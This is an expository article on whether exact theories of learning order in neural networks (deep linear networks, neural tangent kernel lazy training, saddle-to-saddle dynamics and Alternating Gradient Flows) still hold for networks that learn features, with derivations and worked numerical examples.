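# Do exact predictions of learning order hold in neural networks that learn features?

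## Lazy, linear and feature-learning networks, and what it means to predict an order

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It computes the output through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and usually passes it through a nonlinear function. A common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones on the training data. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly moving all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

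A neural network learns some parts of a task earlier in training than others. For a few simplified kinds of network, we can calculate this order exactly, and in the best cases also when the network learns each part. Current AI systems instead use large, nonlinear networks that can change their internal features as they train. How much of the predicted order holds for them depends on what the simplifications leave out.

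### Two ways to make training solvable

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), which argues for a physics-like "learning mechanics", stresses that the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, and that anyone can record every weight at every step of training. Training is still hard to analyze because the weights interact, and how one weight moves depends on the current values of many others. Theorists simplify the problem by making the network linear in one of two places.

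One option is to delete the nonlinear functions between layers, which leaves a deep linear network, f(x) = W_L ··· W₂W₁x, where each W is a matrix of weights. These matrices multiply together into a single matrix, so the extra layers add nothing to what the network can represent, and it will do badly on any task that needs a nonlinear answer. But the extra layers do change how the network learns. The smallest case has one weight a followed by one weight b, so its output is abx, and it is trained with squared error to match a target slope s. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, show that a changes at a rate proportional to b(s − ab), and b at a rate proportional to a(s − ab). If both weights start near zero, they barely move at first, then speed each other up as they grow, and slow down as ab approaches s. A single weight w can represent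 the same functions as the product ab, but it would change at a rate proportional to s − w, so it would learn fastest at the start and keep slowing down, without the plateau and sudden rise of the deep version.

Two techniques in that derivation recur throughout the theory. Saxe and colleagues make the steps of gradient descent infinitely small, which turns the updates into a smooth path called the gradient flow. They also split the task into modes. In a deep linear network, a mode is a singular direction of the correlation between inputs and outputs. It pairs one pattern across the inputs with one pattern across the outputs, and its singular value s measures the strength of the link. In a data set of living things and their properties, a strong mode might separate plants from animals and a weaker one birds from fish. Under the right starting conditions, each mode follows its own copy of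 the two-weight equations, and the network learns stronger modes sooner.

The other option is to keep the nonlinear functions and make the network linear in its weights. Near its starting weights θ₀, any smooth network is approximately f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀), where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If the weights stay close to θ₀, this approximation holds throughout training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. A lazy network can still compute a very nonlinear function of its input, but fitting it is ordinary linear regression on a fixed set of features, the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀).

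The neural tangent kernel (NTK), K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), then governs training. It measures how far a small training step on one input moves the output at another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that, under their scaling of the weights, it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, though it drifts in finite networks. With a constant kernel and squared loss, the error's component along each eigenfunction of the kernel shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. These eigenfunctions are the modes of a lazy network, and those with the largest eigenvalues converge first.

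A lazy network learns no features, almost by definition. Its random initial weights fix its features, the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), and training only determines how much to use each one. Yang and Hu (2020) showed this in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* using Word2Vec, an early method for learning word representations from text. In the kernel limit, the representations of American cities and states remained essentially random, whereas in an infinitely wide network that learns features, cities separated from states. Yang and Hu consider the lack of feature learning a fatal weakness of the NTK as a model of practice, because pretraining is pointless if it leaves a network's features unchanged.

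Chizat and colleagues found that lazy training also lowers accuracy in image recognition. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a widened VGG-11 network scored 89.7% with normal training and 61.7% when forced to be lazy, which is worse than the 84.2% reported for a method built on random features. Part of that shortfall is due to underfitting, since the lazy network reached only 61.0% on its own training data. A specially designed linearized network in other work reached 77.4%, which is closer to the result of normal training but still below it.

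The two simplifications are independent, so a deep linear network can also be lazy. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) solved a two-layer linear network whose layers can start at different scales, where λ measures the imbalance (W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI). At λ = 0, each mode rises along an S-shaped curve, and the strongest comes first. As λ becomes large, whether positive or negative, every mode approaches its target along the same exponential curve, whatever its strength. Their inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and of equal variance, so the lazy kernel has no large or small eigenvalues to rank the modes by. With the same architecture and data, the initial weights can therefore determine whether the network has a definite learning order.

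### What moves a network between lazy and rich training

The opposite of lazy training is the rich regime, or feature learning, in which the internal features change substantially to fit the task. Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to how a material deforms. A small force stretches it but leaves its internal structure intact, while a large force rearranges that structure.

The simplest control is a number α that multiplies the network's output. When α is large, a small change in the weights changes the output a lot, so the loss falls while the weights barely move. Chizat and colleagues proved that if the network's initial output is zero and the loss is rescaled accordingly, the weights move a distance of order 1/α over a fixed training time. The proof does not require the model to be wide or to be a neural network.

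A small experiment by Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues repeated with α as the control, shows the difference between lazy and feature-learning networks. A "teacher" network with three hidden units generates the right answers for two-dimensional inputs, and a "student" network with 200 hidden units learns to match them. Each student unit has a weight vector in the plane. With α = 0.1, these vectors grow and rotate until they cluster around the teacher's three directions, so the student has found the teacher's features. With α = 30, the vectors hardly move, but the loss still drops. The original version varied the size of the starting weights instead of α, and both kinds of student fitted the training data almost perfectly. With 100-dimensional inputs, the error on new data grew as training became lazier.

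Later work often describes the same control by its inverse. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, divide the output by a richness parameter γ, so small γ gives lazy training and large γ gives rich training. (Readers who go back to the sources should check which convention is in use, since α and γ run in opposite directions.)

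The scale of the starting weights also affects whether a network is lazy. In a network of q ReLU layers without bias terms, multiplying all starting weights by c multiplies the output by c to the power q, so large starting weights act like a large α. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) traced the whole transition from kernel to rich behaviour in simple linear models by varying this scale. However, Dominé and colleagues found that an imbalance between layers can make a network lazy even when the overall scale is small.

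The effect of width depends on how the weights shrink as layers grow. A sum of n random terms of either sign has a typical size of √n, so the natural choice is to divide the last layer by √n, which keeps the starting output at an ordinary size. In the infinite-width limit, this choice produces lazy training. Dividing by n instead makes the starting output vanish, and the hidden weights must then move in a coordinated way to produce any output. Yang and Hu proved that, within a broad family of such scalings, every stable infinite-width limit that trains either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but never both. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends this dichotomy from plain gradient descent to adaptive optimizers such as Adam, and finds that their neural tangent limit learns no features either.

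### Timing, ranking and staging

"The theory predicts the order of learning" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. A timing prediction gives when the network learns each component. A ranking prediction gives only the order in which the network learns them. A staging prediction, the weakest of the three, is only that the components improve one after another, in any order, rather than all together.

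Suppose a guitar teacher expects a pupil to master a first song in week two, a second in week five and a third in week nine. The pupil masters the second song in week four, the first in week eight and the third in week fifteen. The timing prediction was wrong, and so was the ranking, since the first two songs changed places. But the pupil learned the songs one at a time, so the staging prediction was right. It would have been wrong too if all three songs had improved a little every week and the pupil had mastered them together.

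The three also differ in the inputs they need and in how much evidence a success provides. A timing prediction for a deep linear network requires the size of the starting weights, the learning rate and the strength of each mode, whereas a ranking requires only the strengths. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles every learning time but does not change the ranking. A random guess ranks three components correctly one time in six and seven components one time in 5,040. A loss curve that falls in steps supports only staging, unless someone also checks which component was learned at each step.

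### What the exact results assume

Each exact ordering result relies on several, but not all, of the following assumptions. Ordinary large-scale training violates all of them.

- Linearity. Practical networks have nonlinear units. Saxe and colleagues trained one nonlinear network, with tanh units, on the same task as their linear ones and got similar curves, but warned that the match was likely to depend on the problem.
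- A fixed kernel. Networks in practice often operate far from the kernel limit, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes, and their effective kernel moves towards the target function as they train.
- Tiny starting weights. In one of their simulations Saxe and colleagues started each mode at a strength of one millionth. Standard initialization schemes choose weights large enough for signals to keep their size from layer to layer. The exact deep linear solution also asks for whitened inputs and for starting weights already aligned with the task's modes, though small random weights came close to it in simulation.
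- Squared loss. Language models and most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which penalizes the network for giving the right answer a low probability.
- Infinitesimal steps. Yang and Hu call the continuous-time limit often unnatural, because practitioners usually make the step size as large as they can to save time.
- Plain gradient descent. Large models mostly train with Adam or its relatives, which rescale the step for each weight according to that weight's recent gradients.

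These effects interact, so they can't be measured one at a time and added up. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) examines the usual recipe for large models, which combines standard initialization with a single learning rate for all layers. With squared loss, theory predicts two outcomes as the network's width n grows. If the learning rate shrinks as 1/n, training is stable but the hidden features stop changing. If it shrinks more slowly, training diverges. With cross-entropy, learning rates between 1/n and 1/√n make the raw outputs grow without limit, but the loss, gradients and activations remain stable, and at 1/√n the hidden layers keep learning features at any width. Experiments with image classifiers and GPT-style language models, using both plain stochastic gradient descent and Adam, agreed with this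 account. Replacing cross-entropy with squared loss to simplify the analysis would therefore put a wide network in the lazy regime when, as trained in practice, it is in the rich one.

### Why the order matters

If training ran for ever and every route led to the same network, the order of learning would be a curiosity. Neither condition holds.

Predicting the order in which a network learns also means predicting what it will lack when training stops. In a lazy network, a mode with a hundredth of the leading eigenvalue takes a hundred times as long to learn, so it may be mostly missing at the end of training. Jacot and colleagues saw this as a reason to stop early on purpose, since the slow modes may carry more noise than signal. For large models, budget usually determines when training stops.

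Features learned early can also affect those learned later. The simplest exact solutions leave this out, because each mode in the aligned deep linear network and the fixed-kernel network evolves independently of the others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small nonlinear networks to report two independent properties of a string of 32 bits. The easy property was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer, and its share kept growing long after the networks had mastered it. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a wider set of such tasks, Lampinen and colleagues also counted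 every other way a network might encode the hard property's inputs. The gap then vanished, but only for networks that had learned the hard property first. Learning order and feature complexity therefore both contribute to the imbalance. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that making a feature more common in the data can change which feature is learned first, with a similar effect on the representation.

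Early training can have lasting effects even in a network with only linear units. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, built a deep linear network with two parallel pathways and temporarily blocked learning in one of them. When they blocked it for the first 150 passes through the data, every feature stayed in the other pathway permanently. A block of the same length starting at pass 750 changed almost nothing, and one in the middle of training affected only the modes that the network had not yet learned.

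*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports that deep linear networks that combine several sources of input in a shared layer eventually discard a poor early arrangement and return to the best solution. The two-pathway network behaves differently, probably because any division of a feature between its pathways fits the data equally well, so no error remains to change the early division. In the shared-layer network, the early arrangement fits the data less well, and gradient descent corrects it. The paper's nonlinear networks did not correct it, and losing one source of input during that early phase could impair them permanently.

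## The exact ordering results and the assumptions behind them

Deep linear networks and lazy networks each have an order of learning that follows from a few lines of calculus. The simplest data set for comparing them has several uncorrelated input features, each of which determines one output of its own. Two numbers describe a feature. Its variance λ measures how much it varies across the data. Its correlation s, the average of input times target, measures how strongly the data link it to its output. The best linear prediction multiplies the input by s/λ, the feature's target weight. A deep linear network that starts from small weights learns features roughly in order of s, and a lazy one learns them in order of λ. (Dominé and colleagues write λ for the imbalance between layers. Here that imbalance is δ.)

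### Deep linear networks: correlation sets the order

Take the two-weight network again, now with weights w₁ and w₂ and an input of variance λ. The product a = w₁w₂ is the strength of the mode. Averaged over the data, the squared loss for the mode is ½λa² − sa plus a constant, so the data enter only through s and λ. In suitable units of time, gradient flow then gives

dw₁/dt = w₂(s − λa) and dw₂/dt = w₁(s − λa).

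By the product rule, da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − λa). If the two weights start out equal and positive, they receive equal updates and stay equal, so w₁² + w₂² is always 2a. That leaves one equation for each mode:

da/dt = 2a(s − λa).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing in a limited habitat. While a is tiny, the term λa hardly matters, and a grows like e^(2st). The variance takes effect only later, when it determines where the growth stops. From a starting strength a₀, the solution is

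a(t) = (s/λ) / [1 + (s/(λa₀) − 1)e^(−2st)],

an S-shaped curve that levels off at the target weight s/λ. It reaches half that height at time ln(s/(λa₀) − 1)/(2s).

Saxe and colleagues derived this in 2013 for λ = 1 and noted in an appendix that it extends to unequal variances. In their version, a mode that starts at strength ε comes within ε of its target in a time of about (1/s)·ln(s/ε). Learning time is therefore inversely proportional to the correlation s, apart from a logarithmic factor. Shrinking the starting strength from a thousandth to a millionth only roughly doubles the time.

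The same formula explains the plateaus. A mode takes a time of about 2.2/s to climb from 10% to 90% of its target, however small it starts. Smaller starting weights only lengthen the wait before the climb. If the weights start small enough, a strong mode can finish climbing before a weaker one has visibly begun.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, showed that this staging can cause temporary errors. Their data set lists the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Once the network has learned to separate animals from plants but not yet birds from fish, it partly predicts that a salmon can fly. This prediction rises and then falls, even though the data don't change. A single-layer linear network trained on the same data provably never makes this kind of error, because each of its predictions moves steadily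 towards the right value.

### Lazy networks: the kernel's eigenvalues set the order

In a lazy network, a training step on input x′ moves the output at x in proportion to the kernel K(x, x′) and to the error at x′. Let r(x) be the remaining error, the target minus the output. Under gradient flow with squared loss,

dr(x)/dt = −average over x′ of K(x, x′)r(x′).

An eigenfunction φ of the kernel is a function that this averaging only rescales, so the average of K(x, x′)φ(x′) over x′ equals λφ(x), where λ is the eigenvalue. If c is the amount of φ in the error, then dc/dt = −λc, and so c(t) = c(0)e^(−λt). The share of φ that the network has learned by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which reaches one half at time ln 2/λ. A stronger target makes c(0) larger, but c(0) cancels out of the share, so the strength of the target does not affect the order in which the network learns the eigenfunctions.

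For a linear model with a single layer, K(x, x′) is the dot product of the inputs. If the features are uncorrelated, its eigenfunctions are the features themselves and its eigenvalues are their variances, so λ can stand for both.

This calculation treats the kernel as exactly constant. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves a version for two-layer ReLU networks of finite width trained in discrete steps. Given enough data and a wide enough network, the error along the leading eigenfunctions shrinks at least as fast as (1 − λ)^T over T steps, down to a small remainder. Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue in the leading group. The required width grows as λ shrinks, so a fairly narrow network can learn the leading modes even when it can't fit the rest. The required amount of data depends on the gap between λ and the next eigenvalue down,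 so the theorem is weakest for modes that are nearly tied.

The tendency to learn modes with large eigenvalues first is called spectral bias, because these modes often have low frequency, so they vary slowly across the inputs. A typical kernel has a large value for similar inputs and a small value for dissimilar ones, so multiplying a function by the kernel and averaging over the inputs blurs the function. Blurring leaves a slow wave mostly intact, since neighbouring points have nearly the same height, but it flattens a fast wave because neighbouring peaks and troughs cancel. Slow waves therefore have larger eigenvalues. In very deep networks, the link between the kernel and similarity can become exact. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) shows that for suitably initialized networks, in the limit of infinite width and then infinite depth,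 the NTK becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's responses to the two inputs.

For inputs spread evenly around a circle, we can calculate the eigenvalues from the kernel formula that Cao and colleagues give for an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network. A constant function has eigenvalue 0.51, a wave with one cycle around the circle 0.38, one with two cycles 0.10 and one with four cycles 0.0095. The four-cycle wave therefore takes about 40 times as long to learn as the one-cycle wave. Because the units in this network have no bias terms, every odd frequency above one has eigenvalue zero, so the lazy network never learns the three-cycle wave. "Low frequencies first" is a good summary of many kernels, but the prediction is about eigenvalues, which depend on the architecture and the distribution of inputs.

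### One data set, two orders

The two theories' predictions can differ even on a linear task with two inputs and two outputs. Feature A has variance 1 and target weight 1, so its correlation with its output is s = 1. Feature B has variance 0.5 and target weight 4, so s = 0.5 × 4 = 2. The features are uncorrelated, and each determines only its own output.

In the lazy case, with the kernel scaled so that its eigenvalues equal the variances, A is half learned at ln 2/1 ≈ 0.69, before B at ln 2/0.5 ≈ 1.39. In the two-layer linear network with equal layers and a starting strength of 0.001, B is half learned at ln(3,999)/4 ≈ 2.07, before A at ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45. We can compare the order between the two cases but not the times, which depend on how we scale the kernel.

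The reversal depends on B's target weight. If that weight is 2 instead of 4 and nothing else changes, B's lazy time stays at 1.39, but its time in the deep linear network rises to 3.80, so A is learned first in both.

"First" here means first to reach half of its own target. If we instead measured when each weight passed 0.5, B would come first in the lazy network too, at time 0.27 against 0.69 for A, because B's target is four times as large. An experiment that compares these theories therefore has to choose its measure of learning in advance.

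The two theories give the same order when all features have the same target weight, because s is then proportional to λ. One example is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, where every target weight is 1. Another is a linear model of generative training in *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026), where learning times were close to inversely proportional to the same eigenvalue for both deep and shallow models.

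The exact results therefore don't give a single prediction that a feature-learning network could confirm or violate. A network may learn the high-variance or low-frequency parts of a task first because of its initial kernel, because of the correlations in its data, or for some other reason. Only tasks in which the kernel and the correlations rank the components differently can separate these explanations.

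### Between the two extremes

Both orders come out of the same equation. Without the assumption that the weights start equal, the difference of their squares, δ = w₁² − w₂², still never changes under gradient flow. The sum of the squares is then √(δ² + 4a²), so

da/dt = √(δ² + 4a²)·(s − λa).

When δ = 0, this is the logistic equation again. When δ is much larger than a, the square root is almost constant, so the mode approaches its target exponentially at rate |δ|λ. This is the lazy result. Here the larger layer acts as a fixed set of features, and the smaller one learns to use them.

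Integrating this equation for features A and B gives the following half-learning times. In the two intermediate rows, one layer starts at zero.

| Start | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy limit (kernel scaled to the variances) | 0.69 | 1.39 | A |
| δ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | A |
| δ = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 | B |
| δ = 0, starting strength 0.001 | 3.45 | 2.07 | B |
| δ = 0, starting strength 0.000001 | 6.91 | 3.80 | B |

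The order flips at δ ≈ 0.73, when the larger layer starts at about 0.85. A balanced network ends with weights of 1 for A and 2 for B, so the starting weights only have to be about as large as the weights the task requires for the lazy order to appear. With balanced layers, B comes first for any starting strength below about 0.18. The ranking therefore holds for starts that are far from infinitesimal, although the timing does not, as the last two rows show.

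*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves a version in which the first layer is a vector that must also turn towards the right direction. Learning then depends on the sign of the imbalance. If the output weight starts much larger, the first layer turns quickly and the network fits the task exponentially, with an almost constant kernel. If the first layer starts much larger, the network first fits as much as it can in that layer's initial direction, and then the layer turns slowly, which Kunin and colleagues call delayed rich learning. The scalar equation misses this difference because it describes a mode that is already aligned and doesn't need to turn. They conclude that rapid feature learning requires balanced layers in linear networks, but not always in nonlinear ones.

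Dominé and colleagues removed the need for aligned starting weights, provided that the inputs are whitened and every hidden unit has the same imbalance. In their solution, the exponential terms that drive a mode grow at rate √(s² + δ²/4). For two modes with s = 1 and s = 2, the rates differ by a factor of two when the imbalance δ is 0, but by only about 6% when δ is 10. The ranking therefore fades gradually as the imbalance grows. They also showed that ordinary initialization of a very wide network produces approximately the uniform imbalance their theory assumes, so their solutions are not limited to specially prepared starting weights.

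A network can also be lazy for some modes and rich for others. Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, found a formula for randomly initialized linear networks in which each singular value of the learned matrix behaves lazily below a threshold and richly above it. All the singular values start below the threshold, which gives the network time to align with the task. The modes that then cross it converge quickly. The scalar equation has a similar threshold, since 4a² exceeds δ² once the mode's strength exceeds |δ|/2. Classifying a whole network as lazy or rich may therefore be too coarse to predict its learning order, because strong components can leave the lazy regime while weak ones remain in it.

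Large random weights cause lazy training even when the layers have equal scale. In a wide hidden layer, the weights from a feature and the weights to its output start as long vectors in unrelated directions. Their dot product, which is the mode's strength, is therefore small compared with the product of their lengths. The factor that multiplies the error depends on the lengths, so it starts large and changes little, as it does with a large imbalance.

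### What fails when an assumption does

For each mode to follow its own equation, the initial weights must not mix modes, even if they are small. When the weights are aligned in this way, a change in one mode's strength passes through the hidden layer without affecting another. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) states that alignment makes the modes independent, while an arbitrary start adds interactions between them. In Saxe and colleagues' full equations, the two layers' weights for the same mode reinforce each other, while those for different modes compete, pushing each other apart until they are orthogonal. Small random weights therefore drift towards the aligned case, with some delay.

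That argument doesn't settle the general case. According to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), it is still unclear whether sequential learning occurs whenever all the modes interact. The survey also reports that when two singular values are close, the network learns the space that the two modes span together, but the individual directions within it need not line up from layer to layer. Ranking near-equal modes therefore has little meaning.

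Correlated inputs break the rich solution in a different way. The modes separate only if the directions in which the inputs vary coincide with the directions of the task, as they do for A and B. Suppose two inputs both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the target equals the first input. The second input has a target weight of zero, but its correlation with the target is 0.8. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) gives the gradient-flow equations for a two-layer linear network on such data. Under these equations, small weights grow along the input–output correlations, so the network first gives the second input 80% as much weight as the first. It must later remove that weight, and no single S-shaped curve describes the process.

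The lazy theory stays exact here, but its modes are now the sum of the two inputs, with eigenvalue 1.8, and their difference, with eigenvalue 0.2, rather than the individual features. The network learns the sum nine times as fast as the difference. As a result, its weight on the useless input peaks at 0.34, when its weight on the useful input is 0.58, and then falls slowly to zero. Stopping training near that peak would leave the network relying on a spurious feature, an input cue that predicts the answer in the training data but may fail elsewhere. Both theories can describe such a cue, but only after someone works out the modes of the actual data, which need not match the features a person would name.

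Depth changes the timing more than the ranking. For D equal layers and whitened inputs, Saxe and colleagues found that a mode's strength a follows da/dt = D·a^(2−2/D)·(s − a). With three or more layers, the initial growth is slower than exponential, and the plateau lasts about a₀^(−(1−2/D))/((D − 2)s). This time is still proportional to 1/s, but it depends on a power of the starting strength instead of its logarithm. Reducing the starting strength from a thousandth to a millionth lengthens the plateau about tenfold in a three-layer network but only doubles the waiting time in a two-layer one. So predicting the timing in deep networks requires knowing the starting weights very accurately. In a simulation in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), a six-layer network still learned the five singular values of its target in descending order.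 Training on random samples of the data kept the stages but made each mode take longer.

Both derivations also assume squared loss and gradient descent with small steps. With squared loss, the gradient with respect to the output is proportional to the error, which is why the predictions depend on the data only through s and λ. With cross-entropy, the gradient depends on probabilities that are nonlinear functions of the output, so the modes no longer follow separate exponentials, even when the kernel is constant. The continuous-time limit requires steps small enough for the fastest mode. In Saxe and colleagues' 2018 account, the learning rate must be far below 1/(s₁P), where s₁ is the largest singular value and P is the number of training examples. The 1/s rule is also specific to gradient descent. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) derives that under spectral gradient descent, a different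 update rule, all modes of a deep linear network grow at the same speed, so the weaker ones finish first.

The rich solution also assumes that the network starts with almost no knowledge. Saxe and colleagues state that it does not describe a network that already has substantial knowledge, because earlier learning can leave the layers unequal and the modes strongly coupled. So even in a linear network, predicting the order in which a previously trained network will learn the modes of a new data set requires both the correlations in that data set and the weights left by the earlier training.

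## Theory for nonlinear networks trained from small weights

In a network with nonlinear units, the modes of a task no longer evolve independently, so the S-shaped solutions for deep linear networks don't carry over. Learning still starts slowly, because the gradient of each weight still contains other weights as factors. Several theories from 2025 and 2026 build on this slow start, replacing linearity with a weaker condition on the hidden units but keeping gradient flow. Most also assume squared loss and small initialization, which means starting weights so close to zero that the network's output is at first almost zero. Some of these theories predict only that learning happens in stages, and the most precise result for deep networks covers only the end of the first plateau.

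### Small networks inside large ones

The point where all the weights are zero is normally a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. Training that starts nearby therefore begins with a plateau. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the loss then drops suddenly as the network moves close to another saddle point, where training slows down again. This repeats until the loss can fall no further. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain where the later saddle points come from.

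Suppose a network with one hidden unit, which is too small to fit the data, trains until its gradient is zero. If we add a second hidden unit with all its weights set to zero, the output doesn't change and the gradient is still zero. The new unit's output weight receives no gradient because the unit's activation is zero, and its input weights receive none because its output weight is zero. The best one-unit solution is therefore also a stationary point of the two-unit network and, by the same argument, of a network with a thousand units. In the wider network it is usually a saddle point, because the loss could fall if the added units' weights grew.

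Zhang and colleagues call these stationary points embedded fixed points and prove that they exist for any training data and in networks of any depth. The units can be ordinary neurons, convolutional filters (each of which detects one small pattern anywhere in an image) or the attention heads of a transformer (which let each position in a sequence use information from the others).

Their second result concerns the paths between these points. If two hidden units have exactly equal weights, they receive equal gradients and stay equal. A unit at zero stays at zero, and two ReLU units with proportional weights keep them proportional. Gradient flow never leaves such sets of weights, which are called invariant manifolds. On one of these manifolds, a network computes only what a narrower network could. A small, carefully chosen push away from a one-unit saddle point puts the network on a two-unit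 manifold. Gradient flow then follows that manifold to a stationary point, which is the next saddle point.

This gives a definite meaning to simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simpler functions first. Here a function is simple if the architecture can express it with few units. In a linear network, the number of units needed is the rank of the matrix the network computes. In a ReLU network, it corresponds to the number of kinks, where the function's slope changes. In the other architectures, it is the number of filters or heads.

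But the existence of a route doesn't show that training follows it. A network with random starting weights is never exactly on an invariant manifold, so it follows the route only if one unit, or one direction shared by all the units, grows far ahead of the rest. Counting units also doesn't predict which function the first unit will learn.

### Stages that come from the data and stages that come from chance

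Zhang and colleagues analyse this growth for two-layer networks. They find one mechanism when a unit's response is linear in its input weights and another when it is quadratic. Linear attention, which omits the softmax step that normalizes ordinary attention, belongs to the quadratic case because each head multiplies its key weights by its query weights.

In the linear case, the data separate the stages. Suppose the weights start at size ε, and the two strongest modes have correlations s₁ and s₂ with the target. Along the first mode the weights grow like εe^(s₁t), so they reach a size of about one at time ln(1/ε)/s₁. By then, the weights along the second mode have grown to about

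ε · e^(s₂ ln(1/ε)/s₁) = ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

Zhang and colleagues prove that this estimate of the leakage has the right order of magnitude for the early dynamics from random starting weights. With ε = 0.001 and a second mode half as strong as the first, the leakage is about 0.03, so the network is close to rank one when it leaves the plateau. If the second mode is 0.9 times as strong, the leakage is about 0.5 and the two modes emerge almost together. Shrinking the starting weights reduces the leakage very slowly. At a ratio of 0.9, reducing it to 0.03 would take an ε of 10⁻¹⁵. Many modes of similar strength in a data set will therefore blur both the stages and the ranking at any realistic starting scale.

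In the quadratic case, differences in the random starting weights separate the stages. In the simplest example, a unit's weight follows dv/dt = v², so larger weights grow disproportionately fast. If one unit starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0009, the first reaches 1 at time 999, when the second is still below 0.009. Under ordinary exponential growth, the second would have reached 0.9. A 10% difference in starting weight is therefore enough to give the first unit its own stage, even though nothing in the data distinguishes the two.

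The two mechanisms respond differently to changes in the network and the data, and simulations by Zhang and colleagues agreed with the predictions:

| | Linear networks | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| What grows first | The strongest direction, in all units at once | The unit with the luckiest start |
| Effect of adding units | Almost none | Shorter plateaus |
| Effect of making all modes equally strong | Only the first plateau remains | Plateaus shorten but remain |

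Adding heads shortens the plateaus because the largest of many random starting values tend to be close together. In the example above, a second unit that starts at 0.00099 instead of 0.0009 has already reached 0.09 when the first one takes off.

For linear attention, chance alone can produce steps in the loss curve, so the steps are not evidence that the data contain components of different strengths. The data may still determine which component the network learns at each step, but showing this would require a separate argument.

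The analysis also identifies networks that shouldn't show these stages. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so a two-layer tanh network first develops rank-one weights, as a linear network does. But when tanh units have proportional weights, training doesn't keep them proportional, so no invariant manifold leads the network to the next saddle point. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably lack saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. This supports the warning by Saxe and colleagues that the match with their own tanh network might depend on the problem. The stages also disappear when a single unit can fit the data, as in a linear network with one output.

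Large random weights usually prevent the stages too, because they lie far from any invariant manifold. But the transition is gradual, and at intermediate scales the plateaus fade while the network still learns roughly from simple to complex. Large starting weights can still produce stages if they have low rank, with the loss first falling exponentially and then showing plateaus and S-shaped drops. If the starting rank is exactly what the task needs, the whole loss curve is exponential, although the network still ends with the low-rank weights typical of rich training. An exponential loss curve is therefore weaker evidence of lazy training than people often assume.

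### Which feature comes next

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn the saddle-to-saddle picture into an algorithm that predicts which feature a two-layer network will learn next. At any moment, a few active neurons do all the work, and the rest are dormant, with weights near zero. Let r(x) be the residual, the part of the target that the active neurons still get wrong. The utility of a dormant neuron with weights θ is

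U(θ) = average over x of f(x; θ) · r(x),

where f(x; θ) is the neuron's own contribution to the output. It measures how well the neuron's output matches the remaining error. The algorithm, AGF for short, alternates between two steps.

1. Each dormant neuron turns its weights in the direction that raises its utility, independently of the others, and its size grows at a rate that increases with the utility. The first neuron to grow to a size of about one becomes active.
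2. The active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. This leaves a new residual, which changes the utility of every dormant neuron, and the algorithm returns to step 1.

Dormant neurons don't affect one another because their outputs are too small to change the residual. The algorithm keeps a running total of each neuron's utility, and the neuron becomes active when the total reaches a threshold set by its starting size. If a neuron's contribution is a product of two weights, the threshold is proportional to ln(1/‖θ₀‖), where ‖θ₀‖ is the starting size. Starting at 0.0009 instead of 0.001 raises the threshold by only 1.5%. With a product of three weights, the threshold is proportional to 1/‖θ₀‖ − 1, and the same change raises it by 11%. This is why chance differences in starting size matter much more in linear attention, where each head multiplies three sets of weights.

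In a linear network, AGF activates the strongest mode of the correlation between the inputs and the residual, then recalculates that correlation before the next stage. The recalculation extends the ranking to inputs whose correlations mix the modes, for which the prediction of independent S-shaped curves fails. Kunin and colleagues conjecture the sequence and its timing, and their simulations closely matched the conjecture.

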